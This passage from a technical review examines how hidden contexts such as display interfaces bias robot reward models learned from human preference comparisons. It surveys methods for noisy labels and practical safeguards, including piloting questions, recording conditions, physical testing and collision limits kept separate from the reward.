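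They proved that it ranks the options by their Borda count, a score also used in elections. An option's Borda count is its chance of beating another option, averaged over the other options and the hidden contexts. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

The reason lies in how the fit works. Write $\hat u(a)$ for the learned score of option $a$ and $p(a,b)$ for the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$. Leaving out a small penalty on large scores, the best fit makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

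$$\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}}=\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b)$$

The left side rises with $\hat u(a)$, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

Suppose A is a direct route past a person, B a small detour and C a wide one. People watching top-down video give 60% of the labels, and they all prefer A to B and B to C. People wearing a virtual-reality headset give the other 40%, and they all prefer B to C and C to A.

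| Route | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B, small detour | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C, wide detour | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest fitted reward, although 60% of the labels that compare A with B favour A. With B's reward set to 0, A's is about −0.31 and C's is about −1.55, so the model predicts that people will choose A over B only 42% of the time. Nobody ranked C first in either interface, but if the engineer removes it from the queries, A beats B by 60% to 40% and the robot takes the direct route.

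The result also depends on how often each pair appears. If labellers compare A with B twice as often as they compare either one with C, A and B receive equal scores. If they compare A with B even more often, A wins. Many systems deliberately query some pairs more often than others, which can change the result.

One can at least defend the Borda count as a kind of vote when the hidden context is the labeller's identity, but not when it is the interface. In this example, when the queries include all three routes, A wins only if top-down video supplies more than two-thirds of the labels. A laboratory could therefore change the robot's route by buying a second headset, even if no labeller's preferences changed.

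Hidden contexts aren't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned order of options matches the order of their average values if the context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option, and that variation meets mild conditions. A display that makes people generally less careful might come close to meeting these requirements, but one that favours direct routes does not, because its effect depends on the route.

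They also proved that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. Suppose 60% of people find A better than B by 1 point, and 40% find it worse by 5. On average, A is worse by 1.4 points, but the labels show only that 60% chose A.

### Learning methods for noisy or mixed labels

Methods for handling unreliable labels are mostly based on detecting answers that disagree with other answers, and they differ in the causes they assume for the disagreement. Researchers have tested them on simulated labellers and on existing labels from crowdworkers, but apparently not on labels collected with different displays.

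Filters such as RIME treat a label that strongly contradicts the reward model as a mistake, and either ignore or reverse it. This suits labels flipped at random, but Li and colleagues found that RIME was often not the best of four methods when errors followed a pattern. It came first in 6% of the settings for the running robot, 37% for the walking robot and 44% for a four-legged one. Four equally good methods would each come first about 25% of the time, so RIME did poorly on the running robot and fairly well on the other two.

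A filter can also discard labels that reflect a difference of opinion rather than an error. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of RIME on fixed sets of human labels. In three of five tasks with a robot arm, it did worse than a basic reward model without a filter. They suggest that it discarded answers to close questions, which were ambiguous but not wrong. The filter became more useful when they flipped an extra 30% of the labels in tasks with simulated walking and running robots. It then scored 59.8, compared with 57.0 for a more advanced model that had been ahead on the original labels.

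Other methods change the reward itself. Yuan and colleagues' PrefMoE uses four reward models, called experts, and a small network that sets how much weight each expert gets for each run. With labels from 100 crowdworkers, it averaged 83.5 over six walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for a version with one expert. (The paper's table gives the average as 84.3, which doesn't match its six scores.) With labels from only ten people, the gap almost disappeared. In the robot-arm tasks, PrefMoE succeeded 74.6% of the time and the single expert 73.4%.

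Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to experts that represent different people's criteria. But the network that weights the experts takes only the run as input, not the identity of the person who labelled it. Each run still gets one score, so the scores can't match both people's preferences when two people disagree about a pair. With unlimited labels, PrefMoE would also choose B in the example with three routes. Its advantage may come from applying different criteria to different kinds of run, or from having more parameters.

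Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each option a range of scores. In one version, option $a$ has an average score $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$, and the chance of preferring it to $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s_a$ suggests that a hidden context affects how people judge that option. On chatbot labels, the share of variation that the answers themselves explained was 89% when everyone judged helpfulness and 77% when everyone judged harmlessness, but 53% when the researchers combined the two sets. The method noticed the conflict without knowing which question each labeller had answered. On robot labels, it might similarly show that people disagree about the direct route, but not which interface to believe.

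If the engineer knows where each label came from, the reward model can learn how far to trust each source. Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust, multiplies the reward gap by a trust value $\alpha_k$ for source $k$:

$$P_k(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)}}$$

A source that answers at random ends up with a value near zero, and one that consistently gives the opposite answer gets a negative value, which corrects its labels by reversing them. In a simulated task of sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm, one of four labellers always favoured the worse run. TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, and RIME succeeded about half as often.

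TriTrust works only if reliable sources outnumber reversed ones. In tests that didn't involve training a robot, it recovered the correct reward in all 200 tests with three reliable labellers and one reversed, but in none with one reliable labeller and three reversed. It also assumes that a source is equally trustworthy about everything. Headset and video labels might agree about collisions but disagree about detours, which a single trust value can't represent. If most labels came from video, the method could learn to distrust headset labels even where they were right.

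Some methods limit the influence of bad labels without classifying them. Cao and colleagues learn a correction to a reward that the engineer supplies, so the robot has a sensible reward to follow from the start. Their method still performed well when a program answered wrongly 10% of the time, but they expect more serious human errors to affect it, because it relies on accurate labels to correct the initial reward. *RoDiF* (2026) adjusts the robot's policy from comparisons without fitting a reward model. It builds on a method that gradually narrows the set of possible explanations for people's answers and is designed to tolerate some wrong labels.

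| Method | Extra information it needs | Errors it can handle | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (RIME) | None | Scattered wrong labels | Shared bias; real disagreement that looks like a mistake |
| Several experts (PrefMoE) | None | Some noise and variation in large groups | Opposite views of the same pair |
| A range of scores (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | None | Detects conflicting labels | Which side of the conflict is valid |
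| Trust in each source (TriTrust) | The source of each label | Random or consistently reversed sources | A reversed majority; bias about only some kinds of run |
| Correcting an initial reward (Cao and colleagues) | A reasonable starting reward | A moderate share of wrong labels | Serious or frequent errors |

None of these methods can correct a display that makes nearly everyone favour straight paths. The labels would agree with one another and with the reward model, so there would be no conflict to detect.

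## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Learning methods can't detect an error that nearly all the labels share, so an engineer has to prevent it while collecting the labels or catch it in the finished robot. Most safeguards take little effort, but researchers have compared results with and without the safeguard for only a few. The table lists the safeguards in the order a project would use them.

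| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Shown to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable view, depth cues or several views | Hidden events, misjudged depth | Extra cameras or rendering, longer viewing | Labels from a vision-language model; policies in one case reported without figures |
| Piloting the question | Misunderstood wording | A few extra labellers | Neither |
| Training labellers | Misunderstood task | Training time, less independent opinions | Labels and policies, mostly on the task people trained for |
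| Testing labellers | Careless answers | Rejected applicants, a less varied group | Labels, as judged by experts' answers |
| Keeping one interface | Mixed standards | Hides that interface's own bias | Neither |
| Randomising order | Bias towards a position | Almost none | Neither, though it balances group averages by design |
| Allowing ties and "can't tell" | Forced guesses | Fewer usable answers | Neither |
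| Repeating queries | Unknown reliability | Extra queries | Labels, but only together with other aids |
| Recording the conditions | Hidden context | A few extra fields per label | Policies, in simulations where the source of each label was known |
| Comparing reward models by condition | Unnoticed interface effects | Computing time | Neither |
| Retraining several times | Luck mistaken for an effect | Computing time | Neither |
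| Testing on the physical robot | Invalid labels | Staff, equipment, participants' time | Neither |
| Separate collision limits | Safety traded for other rewards | Unnecessary stops | Neither, for robots trained on preferences |

Several of the later entries are checks. They can reveal a problem, but they improve nothing until someone acts on the result.

### Checking the view

An engineer can first list the events that should decide a label, such as a light collision or a slipping grasp, and then check that people can see them. This is easy in simulation, where records show which clips contain each event. For example, a few people could each watch 40 clips, half of them with a light contact, and say which ones contained it. Someone guessing would get 20 right on average and would get 27 or more only about 2% of the time. If people do no better than guessing, their labels can't teach the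 robot to avoid light contact, even if they answer carefully.

When no single camera passes such a test, labellers can watch several views at once. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) tests whether vision-language models can combine synchronised views to resolve the occlusion and depth problems of a single picture. The models pick the one workable path from several drawn on the pictures. People confirmed that each puzzle had a single right answer, but that check doesn't show how much worse labellers do with only one view.

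*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, showed participants both first-person and overhead videos. The experiment compared ways of asking for preferences, so it does not show that the second view improved the answers. Using two views also means that a labeller comparing two clips has four videos to follow, while depth cues such as OpenAI's white lines add less to watch.

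### Piloting the question

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a text-labelling study in which people judged AI responses for leaks of private information, documents how piloting can change a task. The researchers practised among themselves and then ran three online pilots with five people each. They simplified the instructions, gave each person fewer items, required longer explanations and added a warning for contradictory answers. This example does not show how much the changes improved the labels.

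Small pilots are useful for finding misunderstandings. If a question confuses 30% of labellers, a group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one confused labeller. But five people are too few to show whether one wording shifts the answers more than another. Detecting a shift from 55% to 65%, about the size of the one significant effect in the grid-world wording experiment, takes roughly 370 independent labels per wording.

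Robot studies could also copy how *PrivacyAlign* uses on-screen aids. Labellers answer before they see an AI-written comparison of the two responses, and can then revise their answer. A robot interface could ask for a choice from the video alone, then show a chart of contact force and accept a second answer. Keeping both answers would show how often the chart changed people's minds.

### Training and testing labellers

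Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected comparisons from about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics. For a simulated left turn in traffic, the researchers checked the workers' answers against their own. Workers agreed with the researchers more often after seeing five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained than after reading only a description of the task. Agreement reached 98% when the researchers also discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a set of expert answers.

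The last step was bound to raise the figure, because it removed answers that differed from the experts'. Policies trained on crowd labels completed the left turn in 70% of runs, compared with 52% for policies trained on labels that a program computed from the hand-written reward. The researchers didn't train a policy on unfiltered crowd labels, so the filter's effect on driving is unknown.

*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) measured how training people to score a robot's movements affected what the robot learned. In the study, 20 novices taught a small robot arm by scoring eight of its movements with a slider. They all then did exercises that varied one thing at a time, such as the distance from the target or the size of the movement. For half of them, a second bar on the screen showed the ideal score. Everyone taught two skills both before and after the exercises,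 which covered only one of the skills. The table gives the changes for the ten people who saw the ideal scores.

| | Reaching a point (practised) | Reaching a line (not practised) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in people's scores | 83% lower | 64% lower |
| Error in the robot's path | 89% lower (p = 0.013) | 70% lower (p = 0.27) |

The other group didn't improve significantly on either skill, so practice alone doesn't explain the gains. According to the abstract, the training caused a 70% improvement in the robot's performance on the unpractised skill, but with p = 0.27 the improvement could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of reaching the line earn the same reward, which would make the robot's path a poor measure of the teaching.

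The p-values for people's scores, one of them about $10^{-13}$, are too small for a study of ten people. The researchers used a Wilcoxon test, which can't give a two-sided p-value below about 0.002 with ten before-and-after pairs, so they probably treated all 80 scores as independent. The improvement is still large enough to be convincing.

The trainees learned the researchers' formula. In one exercise, the largest movement reached the target but received the lowest possible score, −100, because the formula penalises large movements. Sun and colleagues themselves call this counterintuitive. A novice who scored that movement highly may have been expressing a real preference for a fast robot.

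A test can screen out careless labellers without teaching them a formula. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to compare videos of simulated robots, and used the answers to rank existing policies rather than to train new ones. The first ten pairs were a quiz with known answers, and workers had to get at least eight right to continue. A worker who guesses at random has about a 5% chance of passing, one who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance.

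The quiz pairs were deliberately easy to tell apart, so passing shows that a person was paying attention, but not that they judge similar pairs well. A quiz also needs correct answers, which questions of style don't have. How much the quiz improved the study's 8,749 comparisons is unknown.

Workers also had to describe what each robot did before choosing between them. Jangir and colleagues report that written justifications made the labels more accurate, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible because it is hard to describe a video without watching it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) provides better evidence for a related method, in which people also said which feature of the robot's behaviour mattered to their choice. The robot learned better with this extra information than from the same number of comparisons alone, even though people's answers about features were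 noisy. But answering two questions takes longer than answering one, so it would be fairer to compare the methods at equal labelling time.

Text-labelling projects set similar requirements. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required annotators to reach at least 80% agreement with reference answers and then have a discussion with the lead annotator. According to its guidelines, this process is intended to align how annotators interpret the criteria, not to impose one taste. That is hard to guarantee, because an annotator with unusual tastes can miss the agreement threshold just as a careless one can.

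Strict screening can remove a large share of labellers. In an image-comparison experiment in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), removing people with a poor grasp of probability reduced the number of labellers from 60 to 29. Preferences became clearer but kept the same direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, however, removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Neither result shows which group was right. A robotics project could fit one reward model with the rejected labels and one without them, then inspect any run that the two models rank differently.

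### One interface or several

De Heuvel and colleagues recommend using a single interface, which makes people's answers consistent but not necessarily correct. If that interface were the display described earlier, which makes straight paths look better than they are, people would answer repeated queries the same way and the reward model would predict new labels well, but the robot would still pass 25 centimetres too close to bystanders.

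A second interface can expose the error, because some answers will change. Pooling the two sets of labels doesn't reliably remove it. If overhead video moved the preferred distance 25 centimetres closer and a headset moved it 15 centimetres farther away, an equal mixture of labels would make it about 5 centimetres too close. If both displays moved it closer by those amounts, the mixture would make it about 20 centimetres too close.

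A reasonable compromise is to collect most labels in one interface and show perhaps a tenth of the queries in a second one as well. Both interfaces should show the same kinds of run, or a difference between runs could be mistaken for a difference between interfaces. Deciding which interface gives more reliable labels still requires a check beside the physical robot.

### Order, ties and unclear clips

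Randomising which clip comes first takes no extra effort. The order of whole blocks needs more care in a small study. If 31 people used three interfaces in random order, about ten would start with the headset on average, but anywhere from five to 15 would be unsurprising. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* used a Latin square, an arrangement in which each condition appears equally often in each position.

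That study also stopped its pairwise comparisons after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. The full set of 153 comparisons would take almost exactly 30 minutes at the average pace in the plain version of FARPLS. Participants knew that the robot's behaviour was pre-recorded, so they had less reason to give answers that might please the researchers. RobotArena ∞ made its comparisons double-blind for a similar reason.

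Labellers need two ways to decline a choice. "Equal" means that they saw both runs well and have no preference, while "can't tell" means that the clips didn't show enough to compare them. An engineer can train the reward model on "equal" answers, but a high rate of "can't tell" is a sign that the camera needs moving.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) adds an "About Equal" answer to comparisons of robot runs, with a parameter $\delta$ for the smallest difference that a person can perceive. In a common form of this model, the chance of choosing A is

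$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)}}$$

The chance of choosing B follows the same formula with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "equal". With $\delta=0.5$, people call two equally good runs a tie 24% of the time, and runs that differ by 2 points a tie 11% of the time. The Bonn navigation study forced a choice, so all of those ties would have become A or B.

Letting people decline to compare two clips can also leave gaps in the data. *B-Pref* (2021) includes a simulated labeller that skips a pair when both clips earn too little reward. If people do the same, the reward model gets the least information about failures, which early policies produce most often. Asking "which is less bad?" for such pairs might help, though it also changes the wording of the question.

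### How many queries to repeat

The number of queries the Bonn study should have repeated within each interface depends on how consistent people are. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Errors at that level made little difference to the trained policy in most games but seriously harmed it in Montezuma's Revenge. By the earlier formula, people with a 10% error rate would give the same answer to a repeated query 82% of the time.

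Suppose a new study wants to distinguish that 82% repeat agreement from 69% agreement between interfaces. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two rates. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of pairs of answers needed in each condition is about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\,(0.148+0.214)}{0.0169}\approx 168$$

Five repeats from each of 31 people give only 155 pairs, while six give 186. The requirement rises steeply as the two rates get closer:

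| Repeat agreement | Pairs needed per condition | Repeats from each of 31 people |
|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 51 | 2 |
| 82% | 168 | 6 |
| 79%, as in the plain version of FARPLS | 298 | 10 |
| 75% | 875 | 29 |

These numbers assume that the answers are independent, but a person who is careless on one query tends to be careless on others. The spread between participants in the Bonn study's two-video comparison implies a correlation of about 0.05 between one person's results on different queries. Six repeats from each person would then carry as much information in total as 149 independent repeats, so eight per person would be safer. A study could use about four per person if it compared them with all 25 of that person's between-interface pairs, instead of with only as many pairs as there are repeats.

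Participants would have to answer the repeats in all three blocks to measure repeat agreement separately in each interface. Six repeats per block would add 18 queries to the existing 75, about a quarter more work.

The choice of queries also matters. Zhang and colleagues repeated the same 20 scenes for every participant, so nobody looked inconsistent just because they were given harder scenes. But those 20 scenes may not represent the rest.

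### Recording the conditions

A useful record for each label includes the labeller's anonymous code, the display and viewpoint, the exact question and answer options, the order and length of the clips, and the label's position in the session. The dataset also needs a note of any training the labellers received, anything else on the screen, and how many people or answers the researchers removed. The anonymous codes need some protection because a person's answers over several sessions may reveal more about them than a single label does.

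Some robotics papers already report much of this. *CLARIFY* (2025) gives the length of its clips (1.5 seconds), the number of queries and the full task prompts. It also states that its authors did the labelling, which matters because people familiar with the tasks may judge differently from new users.

Cao and colleagues show why such details are worth having, because theirs let readers ask whether the on-screen totals anchored the answers and check the evidence. According to their appendix, most labellers chose the clip with the lower total in comparisons like the one they illustrate, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. The totals probably still influenced close calls, since the researchers offered them as a tiebreaker.

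Recent research appears to have no agreed standard for reporting robot preference data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that language-model projects also differ widely in how they choose, instruct and check their labellers, and that technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work that treats preference modelling as survey design. Survey researchers routinely publish their questions and how they recruited respondents, and a robotics standard could start with the same items.

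### Comparing reward models and training runs

An engineer who records which interface each label came from can fit a separate reward model to each interface's labels and test both models on held-out headset answers. If the headset model predicts those answers better than the video model does, the models have learned different preferences from the two displays. Random mistakes in the test answers lower both scores, so they don't create a difference by themselves.

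A shuffled comparison shows how large a difference chance can produce. A program gives each participant a 50% chance of having their complete headset and video label sets swapped. After all the swaps, it fits two new reward models. If the two real models differ from each other more than the two models from any of 20 such shuffles do, chance is an unlikely explanation. The Bonn labels would be enough for both tests.

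The policies need a similar check, using several training runs with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices. If runs on the same labels had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in average path length, confirming the half-metre difference that de Heuvel and colleagues found between their headset and first-person policies would take six or seven runs per interface. The extra runs use computing time but need no more time from participants.

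Training with more random seeds doesn't make the preference labels more representative. Ten policies trained on answers from the same 31 people can't show what a robot would have learned from another 31. Drawing participants from the 31 at random, with replacement, before each run would make the results reflect some of that uncertainty.

### Trying the robot with the people affected

Of these safeguards, only a physical test compares the robot's finished behaviour with what people want when they are in the room with it. The participants should include the robot's owner or operator and others who will have to live with it, such as people who walk past it. Each participant could encounter the robot running two policies in random order, then choose between them. If 70% of people prefer one policy, a test with about 47 participants has an 80% chance of showing that preferences are not evenly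 split.

Testing with physical robots is expensive, so studies often use screens instead. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* cites findings that recorded video and physical robots produce similar feedback when the task is simple. Video may be good enough for comparing interfaces, but preferred distances transfer less well from screens to physical robots. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, had fifteen people rate whether its household preferences were plausible. It warns that these ratings don't replace larger studies, longer studies or studies with real robots.

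If the physical test contradicts the labels, the engineer can change the display, or collect some answers from people beside the robot and use them to correct the rest. Nigro and colleagues took the second approach with stopping distances.

### Keeping collision limits outside the reward

Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it can accept a loss on one part of the reward for a gain on another. In the Bonn study, the penalty for collisions was one term in that total, and about one simulated run in twenty still ended in a collision.

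Under the published weights, a robot could accept a higher risk of collision in return for a better learned score. Suppose the hand-written reward gives its extreme values, +20 and −10, for reaching the goal and colliding. After weighting, a crash that prevents the robot from reaching the goal lowers its total reward by 16 + 8 = 24 points. If one route scores 0.2 higher than another at every step on the learned scale of −1 to +1, it gains 2 points after weighting over 50 steps. Leaving out the other terms, the robot would accept a collision risk about 8 percentage points higher to take that route. A display that made narrow passes look slightly better could produce a difference in score of this size.

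A separate limit removes the trade. A small program reads the robot's sensors and overrides the policy when an obstacle comes too close, whatever reward the policy expects. A robot moving at speed $v$, with a reaction time $t$ and a braking deceleration $a$, needs a stopping distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, travels 22.5 centimetres before it stops. The limit has to act at least that far from the obstacle, so the robot may stop unnecessarily in narrow gaps. The limit also can't prevent a person from walking into the robot, or a collision with something the sensors miss, such as a tabletop above the height of a laser scanner.

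Marta and Leite, who worked on the Bonn study, had earlier helped develop a related filter, called a shield, from human feedback. A collision limit is better set from stopping distances and tests, because a shield learned from people's answers could reproduce errors caused by the display they used. Counting how often the limit is triggered also helps check the labels, because a policy that triggers it constantly has learned to drive too close to people, even if it never hits anyone.

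Safety standards and product laws may require limits like these regardless of how a robot was trained. Some of those rules may also cover the preference data, but a developer would have to check this for each kind of robot and country.
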